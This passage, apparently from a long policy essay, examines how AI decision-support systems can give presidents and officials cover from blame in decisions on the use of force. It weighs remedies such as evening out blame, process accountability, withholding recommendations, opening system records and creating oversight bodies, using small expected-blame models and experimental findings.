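Neither the West Point nor the Australian experiment varied the blame that participants could expect, so neither tested cover. Like the experiments with drone images, both measured the choices people made, not how closely they examined the advice. Kahn and colleagues also warn that procedures might instruct staff to trust an AI system more than its accuracy deserves, a risk their experiment left out. A cadet who ignores a wrong label in a laboratory might accept it in a headquarters that requires a written explanation for ignoring it.

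No experiment of this kind has tested heads of government. Compared with cadets, they have more time for a few important decisions, large staffs who can check things for them, and far more to lose from public blame. Staff could make it easy for a president to scrutinize advice, but they also make it easier to assume that somebody else has already done it.

### Doubts on file

A president who orders a review of an AI's recommendation can't know what it will find, and the results may later reach an inquiry or a newspaper. A leader who could otherwise blame the AI's advice can therefore be worse off with a review than without one, even if the review takes no money or effort.

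Suppose the president thinks the advice is 70 per cent likely to be right and expects only 4 units of blame for following it if it is wrong. Without a review, the expected blame is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. A review is equally likely to raise the president's estimate to 80 per cent or, by producing doubts, to lower it to 60. The president would follow the advice in both cases. But if the doubts are recorded, the president can no longer claim to have trusted the advice, and a mistake brings the full 12 units. The expected blame with a review is half of 0.2 × 4 plus half of 0.4 × 12, or 2.8, so the review more than doubles the expected blame without changing the decision.

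Leaders can also be blamed for failing to ask. If an inquiry therefore raises the blame for following wrong advice unchecked from 4 to 10 units, the expected blame without a review rises to 3.0, and ordering the review becomes slightly safer. Holmes took this approach when she found that Scott Morrison had not made the obvious inquiry about Robodebt's legality, but the Agranat Commission did not apply it to Moshe Dayan. A minister who studied both cases would see that ignorance sometimes protects leaders from blame, but couldn't predict whether it would do so in their own case.

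No experiment has tested whether leaders avoid asking questions so as not to create a record that could hurt them later. The cases show only that such records can hurt a leader, as the lawyers' early warnings about Robodebt hurt Morrison. To show that a leader had avoided creating one, a historian would need evidence of a question the leader thought of and chose not to ask, and people don't write those down.

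AI could strengthen this incentive. A president can ask a trusted adviser in private how sure the analysts are, perhaps without leaving a record. If the president or an aide types the same question into a decision-support system, the software may store the question and the answer. An answer such as "the estimate relies on images from last year" would be very useful in deciding whether to strike, but a record of it would be very damaging afterward.

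### Questioning only the advice one dislikes

Leaders might accept advice that suits them and question the rest, rather than question all advice less. Researchers call this pattern selective adherence, and it could make scrutiny both rarer and misleading.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Human AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for selective adherence and automation bias. In their first experiment, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. The prediction came from either an algorithm or a human expert. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

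The second experiment confirmed this result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow the advice when it predicted poor performance for a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference. This suggests the advice was persuasive partly because it matched what some participants already believed.

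A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, but this time found no selective adherence either. The researchers ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities relied on an algorithm that produced discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination and biased algorithms. Officials may also have learned that following such advice could get them into trouble, in which case losing cover made them more careful. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and some civil servants may have given the answers they thought they should.

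Dutch police officers followed a similar pattern with less sensitive advice. *'Just like I thought'* (2023) found that they trusted and followed an AI system's recommendations when these matched their own professional judgement. In interviews for Snow's *From Satisficing to Artificing*, most officials who deal directly with the public said they combined algorithmic tools with their own judgement, some said they ignored the tools, and very few said they deferred to them. Deference could be more common than they reported, because officials may not like to admit that they do what the software recommends.

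All of this counts against the idea that people simply obey machines, but none of these studies directly measured how closely people scrutinized the advice. Someone may follow welcome advice because they never checked it, or because they checked it and found it agreed with other things they knew.

The model shows why a leader with cover could deliberately behave this way. Suppose striking is worth 3 units to the president for other reasons, perhaps because it would please an ally. The advice seems 70 per cent likely to be right, F is 4, and a check still subtracts 2.

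If the system recommends a strike, finding an error spares the president 4 units of blame but means giving up the strike, which is worth 3. Checking is therefore worth 0.3 × (4 − 3) = 0.3. If the system recommends holding back, finding an error spares the president the blame and provides a reason to strike, so checking is worth 0.3 × (4 + 3) = 2.1. The president therefore checks the advice to hold back but accepts the advice to strike without checking. If striking were worth more than 4 units, the president would prefer not to know about an error in the advice to strike, even if checking took no time or effort.

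Even honest checks can then lead to worse decisions. Suppose the missiles are harmless, and the system wrongly recommends a strike 30 per cent of the time in such situations. A president who accepts the first answer faces that 30 per cent risk. If the president instead accepts "strike" but asks for a fresh analysis after "hold back", the risk of a wrong recommendation to strike rises to 1 − (0.7 × 0.7), or 51 per cent, provided the two analyses err independently. The records would show that the president questioned the advice and then followed it.

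## What could weaken the incentive to defer?

A president who questions only unwelcome advice may just be looking for an excuse to reject it, even if the questions are well documented, so a remedy that only produces more paperwork would achieve little. A useful remedy would make leaders face similar blame for wrongly following advice and for wrongly overriding it, so that they choose whichever option seems more likely to be right. It would also preserve their incentive to check the advice.

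### Evening out the blame

Take again a leader who expects 4 units of blame for wrongly following advice (F) and 12 for wrongly overriding it (O). This leader follows any advice that seems more than 25 per cent likely to be right. Reformers could make the two equal by raising F to 12 or by cutting O to 4. Either change moves the threshold to 50 per cent, but they have very different effects on checking:

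| Blame the leader expects | Follows advice that seems more likely to be right than | Value of a full check on advice that seems 70% likely to be right | Makes a check costing 2 units when the advice seems |
|---|---|---|---|
| F = 4, O = 12 | 25% | 1.2 | 17–50% likely to be right |
| F = 12, O = 12 | 50% | 3.6 | 17–83% likely to be right |
| F = 4, O = 4 | 50% | 1.2 | Never |

Reducing O frees leaders to use their own judgement, but it also leaves them with so little to lose that checking is never worth the effort. This problem is smaller if leaders also care about the harm itself.

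*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) makes a related point about intelligence analysts. An analyst judging whether a country is building nuclear weapons can miss a real programme or raise a false alarm. Penalising one error more heavily changes how often analysts make each kind, but doesn't make them better at telling whether a programme exists. That requires better information or better ways of using it.

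Punishing leaders more for every mistake wouldn't even out the blame. If F and O both triple, to 12 and 36, the threshold stays at 25 per cent. For a leader who also counts the harm from a mistake as 8 units, it falls from 37.5 to about 31 per cent, because blame matters more relative to the harm. This leader has more reason to check the advice, but is also more willing to follow it when it is probably wrong.

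### Why more accountability can make leaders defensive

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed a large body of research on how having to answer to others affects people's judgements and choices. The effects depend heavily on the form the accountability takes. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, later said in an interview that most forms do not improve judgement (Beck, 2017, *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*). People become more self-critical when they know before deciding that they will have to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know. They must also feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

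Presidents seldom decide under those conditions. Pollsters tell them what their audience thinks, and people who know what their audience wants tend to move towards it. A president whose party admires military AI could satisfy the party by following the AI's recommendation. A president can't undo a strike once it has happened, and people in that position put their effort into finding reasons why they were right. *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability*, a 1989 experiment, tested these predictions about when people conform, think flexibly or defend themselves.

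Tetlock and Mellers add that accountability can make people more averse to risk and more committed to failing plans. It can also make forecasters stay close to the consensus, because they assume they can't all be fired. An officer who follows the same official system as every other officer has similar protection.

Most of this evidence comes from laboratories, but *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting with staff from advertising agencies. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to, even if it was not the most accurate. Tetlock warns against applying such findings directly to politicians, who are much better than ordinary people at making a rash decision look bold.

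### Judging the decision or the result

People under outcome accountability answer for their results, and people under process accountability answer for how they reached their decisions. A president who tested the intelligence thoroughly but was unlucky would do badly under the first and well under the second. But under process accountability, officials can also excuse a bad result by saying that they followed best practice. If best practice means consulting the AI system, they can defend themselves by saying that they consulted it.

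Many researchers have favoured process accountability, because pressure for results can make people anxious and defensive. The evidence is mixed. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) found in three studies that process accountability improved judgement in fairly simple tasks but not in more complex ones.

The largest test took place in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, followed 1,850 people who answered up to 137 questions over ten months, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to be accountable for their accuracy, the quality of their process, or both equally. All had the same training. Process scores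 depended partly on how much work forecasters did, such as how often they updated their forecasts, and partly on how useful other forecasters found their explanations.

The researchers averaged each group's forecasts and scored them from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). Always answering "50 per cent" to yes-or-no questions would score 0.5. The group accountable for accuracy scored 0.28, the group accountable for process scored 0.33, and the group accountable for both scored 0.30. But forecasters accountable for process, who had to explain themselves, did more to improve other people's forecasts. A separate group with no accountability scored 0.41, but its members were not well matched with the others.

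Outcome accountability worked well here partly because forecasters found out about three times a month whether they were right. Leaders deciding on war rarely get such feedback. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) argues that it is nearly impossible to prove afterwards that advice to start a war was wrong. If a leader attacks because an AI system interpreted troop movements as preparation for an invasion, nobody can observe whether the troops would have invaded.

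A sensible approach would be to judge military forecasting systems and the analysts who use them by their accuracy, since they make many smaller predictions that can be scored. Leaders would be judged mainly by how they decided, and should get credit for testing the advice, not just for consulting it. Tetlock and Mellers also recommend experimenting with mixtures of the two standards, although they were writing about analysts, not heads of government.

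### Reasons for following as well as overriding

Kentucky's judges had to give a reason only if they overrode the recommendation. Even a small burden like this can affect close decisions. Suppose a mistake brings 12 units of blame either way, but having to write reasons for an override always adds a burden equal to 2 units. The leader then follows advice that seems more than about 42 per cent likely to be right (10/24), rather than more than 50 per cent. Requiring reasons for following as well would move the threshold back to 50 per cent.

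The experiment with sales forecasts comes close to testing this. Managers changed a human expert's forecast more when they would have to justify an error even if they had kept the forecast, but this rule made no clear difference when the forecast came from an AI system. The experiment also required a justification only after an error, whereas a leader would have to write reasons before knowing the result.

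Giving reasons could easily become a ritual. Tetlock and Mellers warn that process rules can turn into a show of rigour for outside critics, and "the system recommended it" would satisfy a careless reviewer. Standards that American intelligence agencies already have could make such an answer unacceptable. A 2007 directive requires analysts to describe the reliability of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives where appropriate. A president could be required to do the same, in one page, before ordering a strike.

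Leaders could also record their own view before seeing the recommendation. A president who wrote that an attack was unlikely, then ordered a strike an hour after the system recommended one, would have to explain what had changed. If the advice proved wrong, the record would increase the blame mainly for leaders who had doubted it, while those who had independently reached the same conclusion would keep their defence. The record would also give historians evidence of private doubt, which they usually lack.

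The danger of recording a view before seeing the AI's recommendation is that people defend positions they have committed to. A president who has written "no strike" may reject a correct warning to avoid looking indecisive. Writing down a probability instead of a decision might make it easier to change course. A president who wants protection from blame could also find out informally what the system will recommend and record the same view. All the West Point cadets gave their own answers before receiving advice, so the experiment can't show whether doing so made them more independent.

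### Leaving out the recommendation

Another remedy is for the software to give less advice. McLaughlin and Spiess show that if a decision-maker already sees the full risk estimate, an explicit recommendation adds no information and can only distort the decision. In their model, it is therefore better to give the estimate alone. But people may still treat a high estimate as a recommendation, so McLaughlin and Spiess also consider withholding estimates in the middle of the range, where the right action is least certain.

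In their example where the judge and the algorithm each see one of two random numbers, a judge who never overrides the algorithm gets 25 per cent of cases wrong. If the algorithm makes no recommendation when its number is between 0.25 and 0.75, and the judge decides those cases alone, the overall error rate falls to 12.5 per cent. A judge who always receives a recommendation, is not afraid to override it and combines it perfectly with their own number has the same error rate.

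A judge without that fear gains less from adding a "don't know" category. Even with the best cutoffs, errors would fall only from 12.5 to about 8.3 per cent. This fits McLaughlin and Spiess's finding that withholding a recommendation can be worth more when people are reluctant to override one. They also find that designers should usually give recommendations less often if people are especially afraid to override them. If a system's recommendations to strike are hard to refuse, it should therefore require stronger evidence before making one.

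If the software makes no recommendation, a leader has no official advice to cite as a defense or to go against. Striking wrongly may still bring a different amount of blame than holding back wrongly, but the software no longer adds to that difference, and the leader has full reason to look for more information.

The main problem with withholding an estimate is that it discards information, which in the model leads to worse decisions when the person deciding isn't afraid to override. A president may also treat silence as reassurance, and if an attack followed, critics would ask why the government had hidden a 55 per cent estimate from the president. Staff who could see the estimate would probably pass it on. McLaughlin and Spiess's result is purely theoretical. Evidence from Kentucky supports it indirectly, because adding a recommendation to existing risk scores changed judges' decisions,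 but nobody there tested the effect of removing the recommendation.

### Opening the system's records

An inquiry with access to the system's records could find out what the leader asked, what the system recommended and what uncertainty it reported. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached an output, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for the consequences. Records don't provide accountability on their own, but people can use them as evidence to hold someone accountable.

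The incentive to defer depends heavily on which decisions get investigated. In the earlier case, a missed attack always comes to light but a needless strike does so only one time in three, so O is 12 and F is 4. If routine reviews of strikes double that chance, F rises to 8 and the threshold from 25 to 40 per cent. Checking advice that seems 70 per cent likely to be right then becomes worth 2.4 units, enough to justify a cost of 2. An inquiry that only searches the logs for ignored warnings would leave F at 4 and could raise O further.

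In the Australian National University's *AI Automated Systems and Resort to Force Decision Making*, the law professor Ashley Deeks recommends that defence departments be open about their reviews of AI errors, possibly modelled on reviews of civilian casualties. The Pentagon's delay in publishing its findings on Minab shows how weak such a commitment can be if the department under investigation controls the timing. Toni Erskine and Jenny Davis point out in the same document that a system's outputs are easy to record, but investigators cannot audit every step by which a machine-learning system reached them. Investigators could establish that the president ignored a stated error rate, for instance, but not why the system expected an attack.

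More complete records may also make leaders afraid to ask questions. Better access to records could then lead to less scrutiny, unless inquiries treat failing to ask as a fault in itself, as Holmes did with Morrison.

### Making checks harder to avoid

Several of the Australian recommendations could help even if leaders still have cover. Yee-Kuang Heng proposes a permanent "challenge function", with staff who routinely question AI-supported intelligence before any crisis begins. In the model, a president with cover won't spend 2 units on a check worth 1.2, but would if a standing team reduced the 2 units to 1. If the team reports unprompted, the president can't avoid its doubts by not asking.

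Erskine and Davis warn governments against cutting the time for checks or building deference into their procedures. Erskine also wants governments to state explicitly that political and military leaders remain responsible for starting a war, and that AI advice does not shift or reduce that responsibility. She recommends training leaders in the limits of these systems and designing the software so that it is hard to mistake for a responsible agent.

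These proposals come from a research project funded by the Australian government, and Erskine has also submitted them to the UN Secretary-General. The training and design measures might make a leader less likely to misplace responsibility, but they would do little about a leader who understands the system and wants an excuse. A formal statement of responsibility is meant to remove that excuse more directly. Its effect on blame is unknown, because the drone experiment that included such a statement measured only support for the weapon.

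### A person or a committee to blame

Governments could instead name one person who must answer for relying on the system. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* offers the American navy as a model. A captain can lose command after a negligent collision even if she was asleep in her cabin, because she was responsible for building a crew that could act safely without her.

Naming the president raises the president's F and gives the president more reason to check the advice, but naming an officer could lower it by providing a human scapegoat. If F fell from 4 to 2, the threshold would fall from 25 to about 14 per cent. The officer might also become too cautious. An officer who expects 24 units of blame for wrongly relying on the system and 12 for wrongly ignoring it will reject any advice that seems less than two thirds likely to be right.

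Mitja Sienknecht, a political scientist at the European University Viadrina, proposes a more elaborate arrangement called proxy responsibility, in which someone takes responsibility for decisions made by another person or a machine that cannot bear it. Sienknecht introduced the idea in *The Prospect of Proxy Responsibility* (2024) to address "responsibility gaps", in which a machine contributes to a decision and nobody seems responsible for its contribution. In *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility*, Sienknecht argues that an AI oversight body would create the conditions for assigning this responsibility to individuals.

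Under the Australian recommendations, the body would advise those deciding whether to use force. It would sit within the military and have strong links to political, legal and economic institutions. Its members would include experts in law, ethics and technology, people from civil society, the system's developers, the staff who integrate it into the organisation, and the decision-makers themselves.

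Such a body could fill the gap and still give the president more cover, as Bartling and Fischbacher's measure of responsibility illustrates. Suppose observers put the chance of a strike at 80 per cent after the AI recommends one, and at 95 per cent after the oversight body endorses the recommendation. The endorsement adds 15 points and the president's order adds the remaining 5. If observers hold no machine responsible, the president bears a quarter of the responsibility that falls on people, but would bear all of it without the body. The measure has not been tested on advice, but the managers in the forecasting experiment also seemed to find a human adviser more useful as cover than an AI.

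An objection from the body would have the opposite effect. If it warned that the system was unreliable in cases like this one and the president struck anyway, the president could hardly claim that any responsible leader would have trusted the advice. A president would therefore prefer a body that usually agrees, and might appoint members who are likely to. Including developers and decision-makers adds to the risk that the body will agree too readily, because they would be reviewing their own system or choices.

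Sienknecht mainly wants some human to be morally responsible for what the machine contributes. Reducing the incentive to defer is harder, because the president must also expect to be blamed for acting on that contribution. A narrower role for the body might serve both aims. It could answer for whether the system was fit for use and whether leaders knew its limits, publish its objections after a fixed period, and have no power to endorse a war. The president could then blame the body for a faulty system, but not for the decision to fight.
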